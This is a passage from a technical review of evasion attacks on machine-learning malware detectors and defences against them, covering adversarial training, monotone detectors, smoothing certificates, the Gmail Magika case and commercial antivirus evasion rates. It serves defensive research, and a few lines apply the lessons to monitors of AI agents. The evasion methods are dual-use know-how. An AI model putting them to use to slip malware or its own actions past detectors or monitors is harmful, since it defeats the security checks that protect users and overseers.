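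The share of attacked examples in the training data mattered for the same reason. Raising this share often made neural networks more robust with little loss of performance on unaltered apps. It also made some linear models more robust, but they then performed much worse on unaltered apps. Bostani and colleagues recommend starting with a small share and raising it while monitoring both robustness and performance on unaltered apps. This approach would also have helped in the experiment by Grosse and colleagues.

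Adversarial training also tended to work better when the detector used a small set of features that are present in many apps. Bostani and colleagues compared Drebin's long list of features, most of which are empty for any one app, with the shorter list used by RAMDA. They trained 20 neural networks on each feature set, using the same feature-space attack with different limits on the number of changes. Against the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, 17 of the 20 networks with RAMDA's features had a relative gain above 50%, compared with 12 with Drebin's.

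Grosse and colleagues had found that fewer features made evasion easier, but the two results are compatible. When an ordinary detector uses few features, each feature gives the attacker more influence over the score. In adversarial training, having few features also lets the defender search a larger share of the feature space for weaknesses.

Training on realistic examples usually did little damage to performance on ordinary apps, but it did not reliably make the detector more robust. With RAMDA's features, a linear model's F1 score fell from 71.3 to 51.8 after training on a feature-space attack, but only to 70.9 after training on the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues. Robustness depended less on realism than on whether the training attack changed the same features as the test attack. Unrealistic examples can change those features by luck or design, which may explain why GreedyBlock succeeded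 where slope-following changes to sandbox reports failed.

### Defences against an attacker who responds

Lan and Nait-Abdesselam tested a defence against LAMLAD by adding 200 of its altered feature lists to their detectors' training data. The attack's success then fell by more than 30% on average. LAMLAD never queries the detector, so it could not adapt to the retraining and presumably kept producing the same kind of list.

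The test shows that a detector can learn to recognise some of what one generator produces, and that 200 examples are enough for a noticeable effect. It gives little evidence of how well the detector would do against an attacker who knew about the retraining. Hu and Tan's retrained detector also looked effective until they retrained MalGAN. Even without adapting, LAMLAD still got most of its altered lists past the detectors, unless the drop was far above 30%.

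Jafari and Shameli-Sendi re-tested seven published defences against an attacker who responded to them. Most of the defences had a second detector that looks for signs of tampering. Judging by published results, PAD-SMA was the strongest. It combines a second detector with adversarial training on a mixture of attacks, and in earlier tests none of 15 attacks had evaded it more than 16.55% of the time.

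The new attack evaded PAD-SMA 3.32% of the time when the attacker did not know about the system's second detector, and 94.56% of the time when the attacker took that detector into account. The two tests used the same defence code and differed only in what the attacker knew.

Much of PAD-SMA's earlier apparent robustness had come from weak testing, so the new attack was only part of the reason for the collapse. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also ran older attacks on PAD-SMA with more computing steps, settings tuned to each defence and better rounding, and the best of these evaded it 80% of the time.

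The four defences that used a second detector without adversarial training hardly improved on a plain neural network. The attack evaded each of them more than 90% of the time by changing at most ten features. The three defences that used adversarial training did better, as long as the attacker could make only a few changes.

| Detector | False alarm rate | Evasion rate, up to 10 changes | Evasion rate, up to 50 changes | Evasion rate, no limit |
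|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network without a defence | 3.1% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training in the style of Al-Dujaili and colleagues | 6.5% | 51% | 92% | 99% |
| Adversarial training on a mixture of attacks (AT-MaxMA) | 9.6% | 23% | 65% | 97% |
| PAD-SMA | 10.4% | 36% | 90% | 95% |

A limit of ten changes is probably too strict. The working attack by Scano and colleagues altered more than 20 features on average, so the column for 50 changes may be closer to what a real attacker can do. However, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi altered only feature lists, so their rates are upper bounds.

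The hardened detectors also flagged two to three times as many harmless apps as the plain network, so some of their apparent robustness may come from flagging more apps of every kind. Their alarms would be less reliable for users. If 10% of apps are malicious, as Pendlebury and colleagues estimate for Android, about 78% of the plain network's alarms would be true but only 51% of PAD-SMA's. Lucas and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the false alarm rate constant, so their gains are easier to trust.

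### Attacks absent from training

All of the near-perfect results come from tests in which the attacker used the same kinds of changes as in training. Bostani and colleagues trained neural networks on one attack, then measured how much this helped against that attack and against a different one. Two of the three attacks, EvadeDroid and one by Pierazzi and colleagues, come from research on altering real apps. The third, JSMA, alters only feature lists. The table gives ranges for JSMA because the team tested it with two limits on the number of changes.

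| Features | Attack used in training | Gain against Pierazzi and colleagues | Gain against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Pierazzi and colleagues | 63.6% | 0.3% |
| Drebin | EvadeDroid | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| Drebin | JSMA | 36.3–59.3% | 48.4–50.9% |
| RAMDA | Pierazzi and colleagues | 63.2% | 31.0% |
| RAMDA | EvadeDroid | 86.0% | 84.8% |
| RAMDA | JSMA | 47.8–51.2% | 61.0–65.4% |

With Drebin's features, adversarial training could make a detector much better at resisting one realistic attack without helping against another. Training on JSMA protected against both, even though no real attacker would use it. With RAMDA's shorter feature list, training on EvadeDroid worked very well against both realistic attacks. Bostani and colleagues suggest that EvadeDroid's largely random search covers a small feature space more evenly, while an attack that follows the slope keeps returning to the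 same weaknesses. They also found that the features EvadeDroid changed in training overlapped heavily with those that both attacks changed in the test.

This fits what Lucas and colleagues found with Windows files, where training on Disp protected against attacks that resembled parts of it and training on IPR did not. Protection seems to carry over when a new attack exploits the same features as an old one. The attack's name, its origin, and even whether it produces working malware matter less.

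A defender cannot check this overlap for an attack that nobody has invented yet. Training on several attacks widens the coverage but tends to reduce accuracy. The detector that Lucas and colleagues trained on all three attacks caught 91% of unaltered malware, compared with 95% for those trained on Disp or IPR alone. Companies could add new attacks when they retrain their products for drift, but this only helps after somebody has noticed the attack. Monotone detectors offer broader protection because adding content can never lower their score, whichever generator chose the content.

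Defenders can at least estimate the problem by testing a detector on whole types of attack left out of its training. Lucas and colleagues took the detector they had trained on Disp, IPR and Kreuk and attacked it with a set of changes from MAB-Malware, none of which had been used in training. The evasion rate was 51%, lower than the original detector's 77% but far above the 13% to 21% for the three attacks used in training. Some of the altered files may no longer have worked, so the rates for usable malware could be lower. Anyone who fine-tunes a monitor of AI agents on known attacks could run the same kind of test. The result would be a better guide to how the monitor would perform against a new adversary than its score on the attacks used in training.

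## Detectors that are robust by construction

Adversarial training protects a detector mainly against attacks that resemble the ones it trained on. Some researchers instead restrict the detector's design so that a whole class of changes cannot help an attacker, whatever method produced them. A monotone detector's malice score never falls when an attacker adds content, so it withstands additions of any size, but it is less accurate on ordinary files. A smoothed detector takes a vote over many partial copies of a file. A large enough majority yields a certificate, a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the verdict on that file. Smoothing often reduces accuracy less, but real attacks can exceed the limit.

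### Dilution

Attacks that only add content succeed because many detectors sum the evidence they find. Linear models such as Drebin do this. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, point out that neural networks that read a list of 0s and 1s do it too, because the first layer adds up a set of learned weights for each item present. Added harmless content can then outweigh malicious content that is still in the program, an effect called dilution.

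A hypothetical detector shows how this happens. It gives every item in an app a rating for malice and a rating for harmlessness, and flags any app with a score of 3 or more. A malicious app contains code that sends paid text messages (malice 6, harmlessness 0) and code that reads the contact list (3 and 1). The attacker can add either minor harmless items, such as a calendar (0 and 2), or a popular game library (1 and 5), which is a much stronger sign of a harmless app.

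The table compares three ways of turning the marks into a score. "Sum" subtracts the total for harmlessness from the total for malice. "Maximum" does the same with only the highest mark of each kind. The last column also uses the highest marks but allows no negative weights. In this example, the weights are 1 for malice and 0 for harmlessness.

| App | Sum | Maximum | Maximum, non-negative weights |
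|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, unaltered | 9 − 1 = 8 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 6 |
| Malware with five minor harmless items | 9 − 11 = −2 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 6 |
| Malware with the game library | 10 − 6 = 4 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 6 |
| Harmless messaging app with the game library | 7 − 5 = 2 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 6 |

Adding five minor items gets the malware past the detector that uses the sum. It hardly affects the detector that uses the maximum, because five weak signs of harmlessness count no more than one. Adding the game library does get the malware past that detector, since one strong sign of harmlessness still counts in the malware's favour. With non-negative weights, neither addition makes any difference.

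The last row shows the drawback of non-negative weights. The detector raises a false alarm on the harmless messaging app because the app also sends text messages and the detector cannot count the game library as evidence against malware.

### Why the score cannot fall

Let *S* be the set of items in a program, and let *m*<sub>j</sub>(*s*) be the mark that item *s* receives on scale *j*. The example had two scales, while a real detector may have hundreds. The highest mark on each scale is

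*r*<sub>j</sub>(*S*) = max over *s* in *S*: *m*<sub>j</sub>(*s*),

and the malice score is

*f*(*S*) = *b* + Σ *w*<sub>j</sub> *r*<sub>j</sub>(*S*), with every weight *w*<sub>j</sub> ≥ 0.

Suppose an attacker adds a set of items *A*. The new maximum on each scale is the larger of the old maximum and the highest mark in *A*, so *r*<sub>j</sub>(*S* ∪ *A*) ≥ *r*<sub>j</sub>(*S*). The score therefore changes by

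*f*(*S* ∪ *A*) − *f*(*S*) = Σ *w*<sub>j</sub> [*r*<sub>j</sub>(*S* ∪ *A*) − *r*<sub>j</sub>(*S*)] ≥ 0,

because neither factor in any term is negative.

The proof holds for an *A* of any size, however the attacker chose it. A white-box attacker does no better than one who adds content at random. Side-effect features don't change the result, because they are additions too. But the proof holds only if the detector marks each item without regard to the others and feature extraction still finds every original item after the attack.

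A detector can sum the marks instead of taking their maximum, and its score still cannot fall as long as no mark or weight is negative. Monotone scoring also suits a detector that reads a log of a program's behaviour as the program runs, since no new line can lower the score and the detector never has to withdraw an early alarm. Whether it would suit the trajectories of AI agents depends partly on how often a harmless step changes the meaning of a suspicious one.

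### The cost of security

*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) describes a monotone detector for Windows malware, built from features that an attacker can easily change in only one direction. For example, an attacker can easily strip a trusted company's digital signature from a program but would struggle to obtain one for malware. The detector therefore records a missing signature as 1 and a trusted one as 0. The team dropped features that an attacker could change at will, such as the network addresses a program contacts, and kept about 100,000 of the original 200,000. The guarantee depends on how well the team judged which changes are difficult for attackers.

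Incer and colleagues used data on 1.1 million programs that VirusTotal scanned between 2011 and 2014. They trained detectors on scans from before each of five dates and tested them on the scans that followed. On average, an ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% of the malware at a false alarm rate of 0.9%, and the monotone detector caught 61.9% at 1.0%. They called this loss of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security". It includes the effects of both the constraint and dropping half the features.

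Monotone scoring did not protect against drift. Between February and June 2014, without retraining, a monotone detector's detection rate fell from 57% to 33%, and an ordinary detector's fell from 69% to 45%. Part of both drops is due to false alarm rates, which also roughly halved.

A company can use both kinds of detector together. Incer and colleagues built a combination that flags a program if either detector does, with both thresholds adjusted to keep false alarms at about 1%. One version caught 73% of the malware, almost as much as the ordinary detector alone. The monotone detector in that version caught 56% by itself, so an attacker limited to the changes the team considered easy could hide at most the other 17% that the combination caught.

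Microsoft adopted this arrangement for its Defender antivirus in late 2018. Its monotone models catch less malware overall than its ordinary ones, so it runs both and combines the results. According to Microsoft, one of the monotone models protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else catches, though the company gives no false alarm rate. The monotone models ignore digital signatures, which is safer than counting a trusted signature in a program's favour because some attackers have obtained signing certificates by posing as legitimate businesses.

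The guarantee disappears if the constraint covers only part of the detector. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) reports that a version of MalConv with non-negative weights, supplied for a public evasion contest, had this kind of flaw. Its final step compared an output for malice with one for harmlessness. With non-negative weights, added content can't lower either output, but it can still raise the harmless one faster.

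### MalSets

Earlier monotone detectors were also limited to recognising items on a list fixed in training. In the Android data that Herzog and colleagues used, 85% of the distinct items from the test period had not appeared in the training year. A list of the 10,000 most useful items covered only about 28% of the items in a typical app.

A short list is especially harmful to a monotone detector. If a harmless app contains every item that the detector can read in a malicious one, it must score at least as high, so no threshold can separate them correctly. Herzog and colleagues found that this affected 32% of the malware with the list of 10,000 items and 14% with a list of 100,000, but only 3% when the detector could read every item.

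MalSets, their detector, can process every item that Drebin would extract. A general-purpose text encoder, a model that represents any text as a list of numbers, converts each item into 3,072 numbers. A small neural network reduces these to 200 scores per item. MalSets then takes the highest value of each score across all items and combines these maximums with non-negative weights, as in the proof above.

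The experiment used 224,965 Android apps from Google's store, dated 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. An app counted as malware if at least two antivirus engines had flagged it. Every detector was trained on the apps from 2021, then updated each month with the correct labels of 400 new apps, usually the ones it classified with the least confidence. The results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024.

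Herzog and colleagues compared MalSets with twelve existing detectors and simulated five attackers. All five transplanted up to 100 pieces of harmless apps into each malicious one:

- Blind Random knew nothing about the detector and picked pieces at random.
- Informed Random picked at random among pieces that would add something the detector could see.
- EvadeDroid and AdvDroidZero used the detector's score to guide their choices.
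- The white-box attack by Pierazzi and colleagues always chose the piece that would lower the score most.

The measure of performance is again the F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 100. It equals 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of alarms that are correct and *R* is the share of malware caught.

The table shows the results for the white-box attack. MonoGBT is adapted from the detector by Incer and colleagues, and DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses Drebin's features. The last two columns show a separate test in which the monthly retraining also included attacked apps.

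| Detector | Type | F1, no attack | Evasion rate | F1, attacked retraining | Evasion rate, attacked retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Linear | 30.5 | 100% | 0.0 | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Linear | 26.9 | 100% | 5.5 | 85.8% |
| Random forest | Trees | 38.3 | 100% | 7.5 | 79.6% |
| LSE-Forest | Trees | 24.2 | 100% | 0.2 | 99.3% |
| LightGBM | Trees | 38.1 | 100% | 9.1 | 80.7% |
| MonoGBT | Monotone trees | 23.9 | 0% | 23.9 | 0% |
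| MalCertain | Neural network | 29.9 | 95.7% | 2.7 | 90.7% |
| RAMDA | Neural network | 36.3 | 64.4% | 25.2 | 36.2% |
| HCC | Neural network | 38.1 | 100% | 7.2 | 82.9% |
| TIF | Neural network | 39.6 | 100% | 1.9 | 96.7% |
| DRMD | Neural network | 43.6 | 100% | 32.3 | 26.0% |
| DeepDrebin | Neural network | 37.5 | 100% | 17.4 | 55.4% |
| MalSets without the constraint | Neural network | 48.1 | 96.5% | 36.7 | 24.5% |
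| MalSets | Monotone neural network | 38.4 | 0% | 38.4 | 0% |

None of the five attackers evaded MalSets. The proof already implies this, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software implements the mathematics correctly. Without the constraint, the evasion rate was 47% for Blind Random, 54% for Informed Random, 71% for EvadeDroid and 32% for AdvDroidZero. Herzog and colleagues calculated how each transplant would change the features but did not build the altered apps, so these rates may overstate what working malware would achieve, though this does not affect the zero evasion rate against MalSets.

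The constraint lowered MalSets' F1 by 9.7 points, or 20%. Making the detector monotone lowered F1 by 23% for Drebin, 37% for LightGBM and 65% for DeepDrebin. MalSets lost almost as large a share as Drebin, so it scores higher than Drebin under the constraint mostly because its unconstrained version is so much better. MalSets outscored ten of the twelve existing detectors on unattacked apps, though its lead over the random forest was only 0.1 points, well within the variation between training runs.

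An F1 score of 38.4 is still low. A detector that caught 38.4% of the malware, and was right in 38.4% of its alarms, would get that score. The best detector in the comparison reached only 48.1, so the constraint explains only part of the weakness.

Herzog and colleagues also tested which parts of the design mattered. Restricting MalSets to the list of 10,000 items lowered its score to 35.0, and replacing the maximum with a sum lowered it to 36.3, but no attack evaded either version. Constraining only the last layer of DeepDrebin worked worst, lowering its score from 37.5 to 17.5. The white-box attack still evaded it every time because additions could lower the values that reached the last layer.

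### Attacked apps in the monthly retraining

In the retraining test, the white-box attacker altered the malicious apps from January 2022 onward, and the altered versions replaced the originals among the apps available for labelling. Retraining on these apps amounts to slow adversarial training, because human analysts must first identify the attacks.

It helped some detectors a great deal, cutting the evasion rate from 96.5% to 24.5% for MalSets without the constraint and from 100% to 26.0% for DRMD. It did not help Drebin, and most of the others remained easy to evade.

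The unconstrained version's F1 score under attack was 36.7, and chance could explain the difference from MalSets' 38.4. But in a variant of the test, the attacker kept adding content until the detector misclassified the app with such high confidence that the app was unlikely to be selected for labelling. The unconstrained version's score then fell to 30.3, while MalSets' stayed at 38.4. A company that relies on retraining therefore needs some way to find attacked apps that its detector classifies as harmless with high confidence.

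MalSets had exactly the same score in all these tests, probably because the attacker found no addition that lowered the score and so left the apps unchanged. If so, its retraining data contained no altered apps, and the tests do not show how MalSets would perform against an attacker trying to corrupt that data.

### Learning which features an attacker can lower

An attacker who can replace content as well as add it may be able to lower a monotone detector's score. Suppose the attacker replaces a malware program's call to one system function with a call to another that does the same job. The count for the old function falls by 1 and the count for the new one rises by 1, so the score drops if the old function had the greater weight.

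*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) extends the theory to cover such changes. It starts with the set of changes available to an attacker. If none of those changes can lower any feature, and the detector's score never falls when features rise, the attacker cannot turn a malicious verdict into a harmless one.

They also prove a converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to some transformation of the features followed by a monotone function. The proof assumes that permitted changes never lower the score. This is a stronger condition than their definition of robustness, but the same argument works for the verdict alone. The transformation in the proof ranks programs by the robust detector's own scores, so the theorem shows that suitable features exist but not how to find them.

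Their framework ERDALT tries to learn these features from examples of attacks. Let *δ* be the change that one alteration makes to the feature list. ERDALT's first layer, *L*, computes weighted combinations of the features, and training pushes it towards weights for which no entry of *L*(*δ*) is negative for any *δ* in the examples. For the two system functions, adding their counts together works, since −1 + 1 = 0. A monotone neural network then turns the combinations into a score. Because *L* is linear, a series of alterations changes its output by

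*L*(*δ*<sub>1</sub>) + *L*(*δ*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *L*(*δ*<sub>n</sub>) ≥ 0,

so the score cannot fall.

This proof holds only if the list of possible *δ*s is finite and the training examples cover all of them. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who uses a new kind of change, and adversarial training has the same limit. Gimenez and colleagues therefore describe ERDALT as "empirically robust" and do not claim a certificate.

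They tested it on Windows files, giving each defence 1,033 altered examples to learn from. They then ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that the detector had caught. The table also gives the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. All the detectors in the table used EMBER's features.

| Detector | AUC | Files that withstood all eight attacks |
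|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |
| Random forest | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Random forest without features that attacks had lowered | 95.2% | 100% |

The monotone constraint by itself made the neural network easier to evade. Many of EMBER's features are proportions, and adding content to a file lowers the proportion of what was already there. A detector that is monotone in its features can therefore still fail when content is added.

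ERDALT repaired this, but a simpler method did better on both measures. The simpler method dropped every feature that any of the example attacks had lowered and trained a random forest on the rest. That forest is not monotone, so its 100% result on 200 files is not backed by a proof. Gimenez and colleagues also built a provably robust detector from 40 hand-picked features. Nothing evaded it, but its AUC was only 69.0%, compared with 89.9% for an ordinary neural network with the same features.

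### Certificates from random deletion

Randomised smoothing makes no assumption about which changes are easy, so its guarantee can also cover removals. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) applies it to MalConv. The detector makes many copies of a file and deletes each byte of each copy with probability *p*, which can be as high as 99.9%. MalConv, trained on files with bytes deleted in the same way, then classifies each copy. In the simplest version, the detector labels the file malicious if MalConv labels more than half of the copies malicious.

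The guarantee follows from comparing the original file with an altered one, in which the attacker has inserted, deleted or replaced *r* bytes in total. Suppose we randomly delete bytes from a copy of each file, making the same deletions in the parts the two files share. With probability *p*<sup>r</sup>, the deletions also remove every byte in which the files differ. The two copies are then identical, so MalConv must classify them the same way.

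The copies can therefore receive different verdicts in at most a share 1 − *p*<sup>r</sup> of cases. If a share *μ* of the original file's copies looks malicious, the share for the altered file is at least

*μ* − (1 − *p*<sup>r</sup>).

The verdict cannot change as long as this is above one half, which gives a certified limit of

*r* ≤ ln(1.5 − *μ*) / ln *p*.

For example, if the detector deletes 99.5% of the bytes and 95% of the copies look malicious, no change of up to 119 bytes can make the file pass as harmless. The detector cannot try every copy, so it estimates *μ* from a sample of about a thousand. The certificate therefore holds only with a stated high probability.

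| Dataset | Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | None | 98.9% | – |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| VTFeed | None | 98.9% | – |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

On Sleipnir2, the detector's certified accuracy at 128 bytes was 91%, meaning that it classified 91% of the test files correctly with a guarantee that no change of up to 128 bytes would alter the verdict. The loss of accuracy was much greater on VTFeed, a collection of files from VirusTotal.

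These limits are tiny compared with the files, since the median of 137 bytes is about 0.06% of a file. A better detector would hardly help, because even a unanimous vote certifies at most ln(0.5) / ln *p* bytes, where *p* is the deletion rate. At a rate of 99.5%, that is 138 bytes. To certify a change of 10,000 bytes, the detector would have to classify a million-byte file from copies with only about 70 bytes left.

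Huang and colleagues obtained larger certificates for malware by requiring fewer malicious votes to flag a file. The median certificate for malicious files rose to 582 bytes with no loss of accuracy. According to their formula, a certificate of that size is possible only if the share of copies that must look malicious before the detector flags a file is about 5% or lower.

They consider 128 bytes a useful limit because 83% of the matches from a widely used set of detection rules depended on fewer bytes than that. A small change can therefore defeat a signature, but attackers may make larger ones, and Gibert and colleagues object that attacks on learned detectors usually involve thousands of bytes. Smoothing can help beyond the certified range, but without a guarantee. When Huang and colleagues ran six published attacks with no size limit, the smoothed detector did better than ordinary MalConv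 against four of them.

### Certificates from voting by chunk

Gibert and colleagues obtained much larger certificates by considering a narrower set of attacks, in which the attacker inserts or overwrites content in a few continuous blocks, as many real attacks do, and does not scatter changes across the file. Their detector splits a file into chunks of, for example, 512 bytes, classifies each chunk separately and takes a majority vote, counting a tie as malicious. Because the detector can classify every chunk, the certificate needs no random sampling.

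A block of *q* bytes can affect at most

Δ = ⌈*q* / *z*⌉ + 1

chunks of *z* bytes each, where the brackets mean rounding up. Overwriting a chunk can turn a malicious vote into a harmless one, which reduces the majority by two. Inserting a chunk only adds a harmless vote, which reduces it by one. If *n*<sub>m</sub> chunks look malicious and *n*<sub>h</sub> look harmless, the malicious verdict is safe when

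*n*<sub>m</sub> ≥ *n*<sub>h</sub> + 2Δ for overwriting, or *n*<sub>m</sub> ≥ *n*<sub>h</sub> + Δ for insertion.

The detector handles insertions by first padding each section of the file to a whole number of chunks, so new content does not shift the boundaries of the old chunks.

Suppose a file has 1,000 chunks of 512 bytes, of which 900 look malicious and 100 look harmless. The malicious-looking chunks outnumber the others by 800, so no single insertion of up to 409,088 bytes, about 80% of the file's size, can change the verdict. Overwriting up to 204,288 bytes, about 40% of the file, can't change it either.

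Gibert and colleagues tested the method on about 77,000 Windows files of up to 1 megabyte, training on older files and testing on newer ones. With MalConv and 512-byte chunks, the method classified 96.1% of unaltered files correctly, compared with 97.0% for ordinary MalConv.

| Size of the change, relative to the file | Certified accuracy, content inserted | Certified accuracy, content overwritten |
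|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 93.5% |
| 20% | 93.7% | 88.2% |
| 30% | 91.6% | 80.5% |
| 40% | 88.5% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 85.6% | 0% |
| 80% | 65.1% | 0% |
| 90% | 43.1% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

They also attacked 500 malicious files with a combination of several published methods. Ordinary MalConv's detection rate fell from 94.2% to 33.0%, while the chunk-voting version's fell from 96.8% to 85.2%. The benefit was much smaller for MalConvGCT, a later design: chunk voting caught 83.0% of the attacked files and the ordinary version caught 81.0%.

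RS-Del caught 66.0% of the attacked files when combined with MalConv. This comparison probably understates how well RS-Del works, because Gibert and colleagues deleted only 3% of the bytes, while Huang and colleagues had deleted at least 90%.

The certificate fails when the insertion is as large as the file itself. The detector takes a majority vote over chunks, so an attacker can again dilute the malicious content by adding enough harmless chunks. Gibert and colleagues acknowledge this and show that detection drops sharply when the inserted content matches or exceeds the original size. Their method makes attackers add far more than the few hundred bytes that can defeat an ordinary detector, but the larger file is just as harmful.

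Flagging a file whenever any chunk looks malicious would remove this weakness, since the detector would then be monotone. It would also cause many more false alarms. If the detector wrongly flagged one harmless chunk in 1,000, and its errors were independent, a harmless file of 1,000 chunks would have a 63% chance of being flagged.

### Removed evidence and poisoned training data

Attackers can still evade monotone detectors by removing or disguising malicious features. Herzog and colleagues accept that this is feasible but treat it as out of scope. Incer and colleagues expected that an attacker could probably find another way to do what a suspicious function does, but that this might take real work. *LLMalMorph* showed that language models have since reduced that work. ERDALT's approach covers replacements only if they appeared in its training data, and the smoothing certificates cover them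 only within limits on size or position.

Neither Incer and colleagues nor Herzog and colleagues defend against poisoned training data. An attacker could release harmless programs that contain features typical of malware, so that the detector learns to give those features less weight. Monotone detectors may be especially vulnerable because they can't use evidence that a program is harmless, so each such feature that loses weight leaves them with less evidence to use. They also need frequent retraining because of drift, which gives the attacker more opportunities to poison the data.

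## Detectors inside real products

The defences above protect a single model, but antivirus products and email services rarely rely on one. They run several checks on each file, and malware has to get past every check that would stop it. This can make a product much harder to evade than any model inside it. But if one check decides which others run, malware that fools that check may avoid the ones that would have caught it.

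### How a product reaches a verdict

Companies keep their designs secret, so researchers piece them together from public documents. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to describe a typical Windows product as three layers, ordered from fastest to slowest. The first layer, signatures, takes hundredths of a second to check a file against a blocklist of byte patterns from known malware and an allowlist of fingerprints of known harmless programs. If the file matches neither list, a learned model examines it without running it, which takes a fraction of a second. If that model is unsure, the product runs the file in an isolated environment for several seconds, and a second model judges its behaviour. Human analysts usually examine some files too, mainly to find new kinds of malware.

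The definition of "unsure" affects security. Let *p* be the first model's estimate of the probability that a file is malicious, and let *δ* be a small number. The product passes the file if *p* ≤ *δ*, blocks it if *p* ≥ 1 − *δ*, and sends it to the behaviour model otherwise. Raising *δ* makes the product faster because fewer files go to the slower behaviour model. It also helps an attacker, who only has to push *p* below *δ* to avoid that model.

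People can handle only a small share of the doubtful cases. *EGAMA-RC* (Nti, 2026) tested a system that accepts a verdict automatically when the evidence is strong and otherwise asks for further checks or human review. It accepted 93% of the verdicts, and 99.86% of those were correct. At that rate, a service that scans a million files a day would have about 69,000 left over, far too many for analysts to read. The leftover share might be smaller in ordinary traffic, since the test data contained much more malware than most users receive.

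A result for one layer can therefore mislead in either direction. Suppose 60% of altered files get past one layer and 20% get past another. If the failures are unrelated, 12% get past both. If every file that fools the second layer also fools the first, 20% do. An attacker can also look for files that get past every layer, so multiplying the layers' evasion rates may make a product look too safe.

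### The Gmail case

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues described an attack on Gmail that avoided the malware detector instead of fooling it. Gmail first checks attachments against signatures. It then identifies each file's type and sends the file to a scanner for that type, such as one for PDFs, because running every scanner on every attachment would use too many resources. One tool it uses to identify file types is Magika, a neural network that Google has also released publicly. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. It is more accurate than the rules Google used before, and it let Google send 11% more files to specialised document scanners.

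Magika identifies file types and does not check whether files are malicious. But if it misidentifies a PDF, the PDF goes to a scanner built for other file types, which may miss malicious content.

Gmail's copy of Magika had the same parameters as the public one, so the researchers could attack it with full knowledge of the model. They first allowed changes that might stop a file from opening. On 1,130 files of 113 types, changing five bytes was enough to mislead Magika 90% of the time. They then tested seven common formats, making only changes that left the files working, and needed 13 bytes to reach 90%.

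That 90% is how often Magika got the file type wrong, not how often malware got through Gmail. For Gmail as a whole, Nasr and colleagues report one proof of concept, in which an altered malicious PDF reached a second account of their own. They had chosen a PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not recognise, so the demonstration hardly tested Gmail's signatures. They also had to get around Gmail's simpler file-type rules, and the change they made to do so may stop some recipients' computers from opening the file. The demonstration shows that the weakness was real, but it gives no evasion rate for the whole service.

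### Raising the attacker's cost

An obvious repair was for Google to replace the public model with a private copy of Magika, trained from a different random starting point. An attack that changed ten bytes and was prepared on one copy fooled the other only 35% of the time. However, an attacker could train several substitutes and search for changes that fooled all of them, which worked almost as well as attacking the private model directly. Hiding which parts of the file the model reads failed against the same method. With enough substitutes, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

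Adversarial training did not solve the problem either. It failed against changes larger than those used in training. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered files, from 99% to 97% when the training attacks changed ten bytes and to below 90% when they changed fifteen.

The defence Google adopted scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten, to blocks of 16 bytes. Changing one byte then changes others in the block in a way that depends on the key, so an attacker without the key cannot predict what the model will receive. The model learns from files scrambled with the same key and can still recognise their types. More rounds would hide the input better, but they would also destroy patterns the model needs and sharply reduce its accuracy. One round adds less than a microsecond per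 file.

Nasr and colleagues tested this defence against a well-resourced attacker who knew the method but not the key. The attacker trained 512 substitute models with different keys and looked for changes that fooled all of them. The attack succeeded 20% of the time with 50 changed bytes.

Encryption accounts for only part of the improvement from 90% at 13 bytes to 20% at 50 bytes, because the first attacker had the real model and the second had only substitutes. Attackers can also change far more than 50 bytes, since most common formats have room for more than 1,000 changed bytes near the start of the file. Even random changes fool the defended model if there are enough of them, and an attacker who can query it directly does better than one who relies on substitutes.

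Nasr and colleagues accept these weaknesses because their goal was to make Magika hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of Gmail's defences. They were not aiming for immunity, which researchers have failed to achieve after more than a decade of trying. Their goal is sensible for a product but difficult to verify, because someone would have to measure how much effort it takes to get past the other parts, and the study measures only Magika.

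### Evasion rates on commercial antivirus

Generators that evade research models almost every time have done much worse against commercial products. In *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate*, Kozák and Jureček altered 2,000 malicious Windows files with five generators, each targeting either MalConv or EMBER. They submitted the altered files to the VirusTotal versions of ten products to which AV-Comparatives, a testing organisation, had given top ratings in 2022. As usual, they left out files that a product had missed before alteration.

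The best single generator was the version of AMG that makes random changes. The best combination used MAB-Malware to alter files again when AMG's changes had failed to evade detection, and it evaded the products 15.9% of the time on average. Judging from the improvements that Kozák and Jureček report, random AMG alone evaded them roughly 12% of the time and MAB-Malware alone roughly 2%. Random AMG's evasion rate ranged from at most 2.2% against the strongest product to 34.5% against the weakest.

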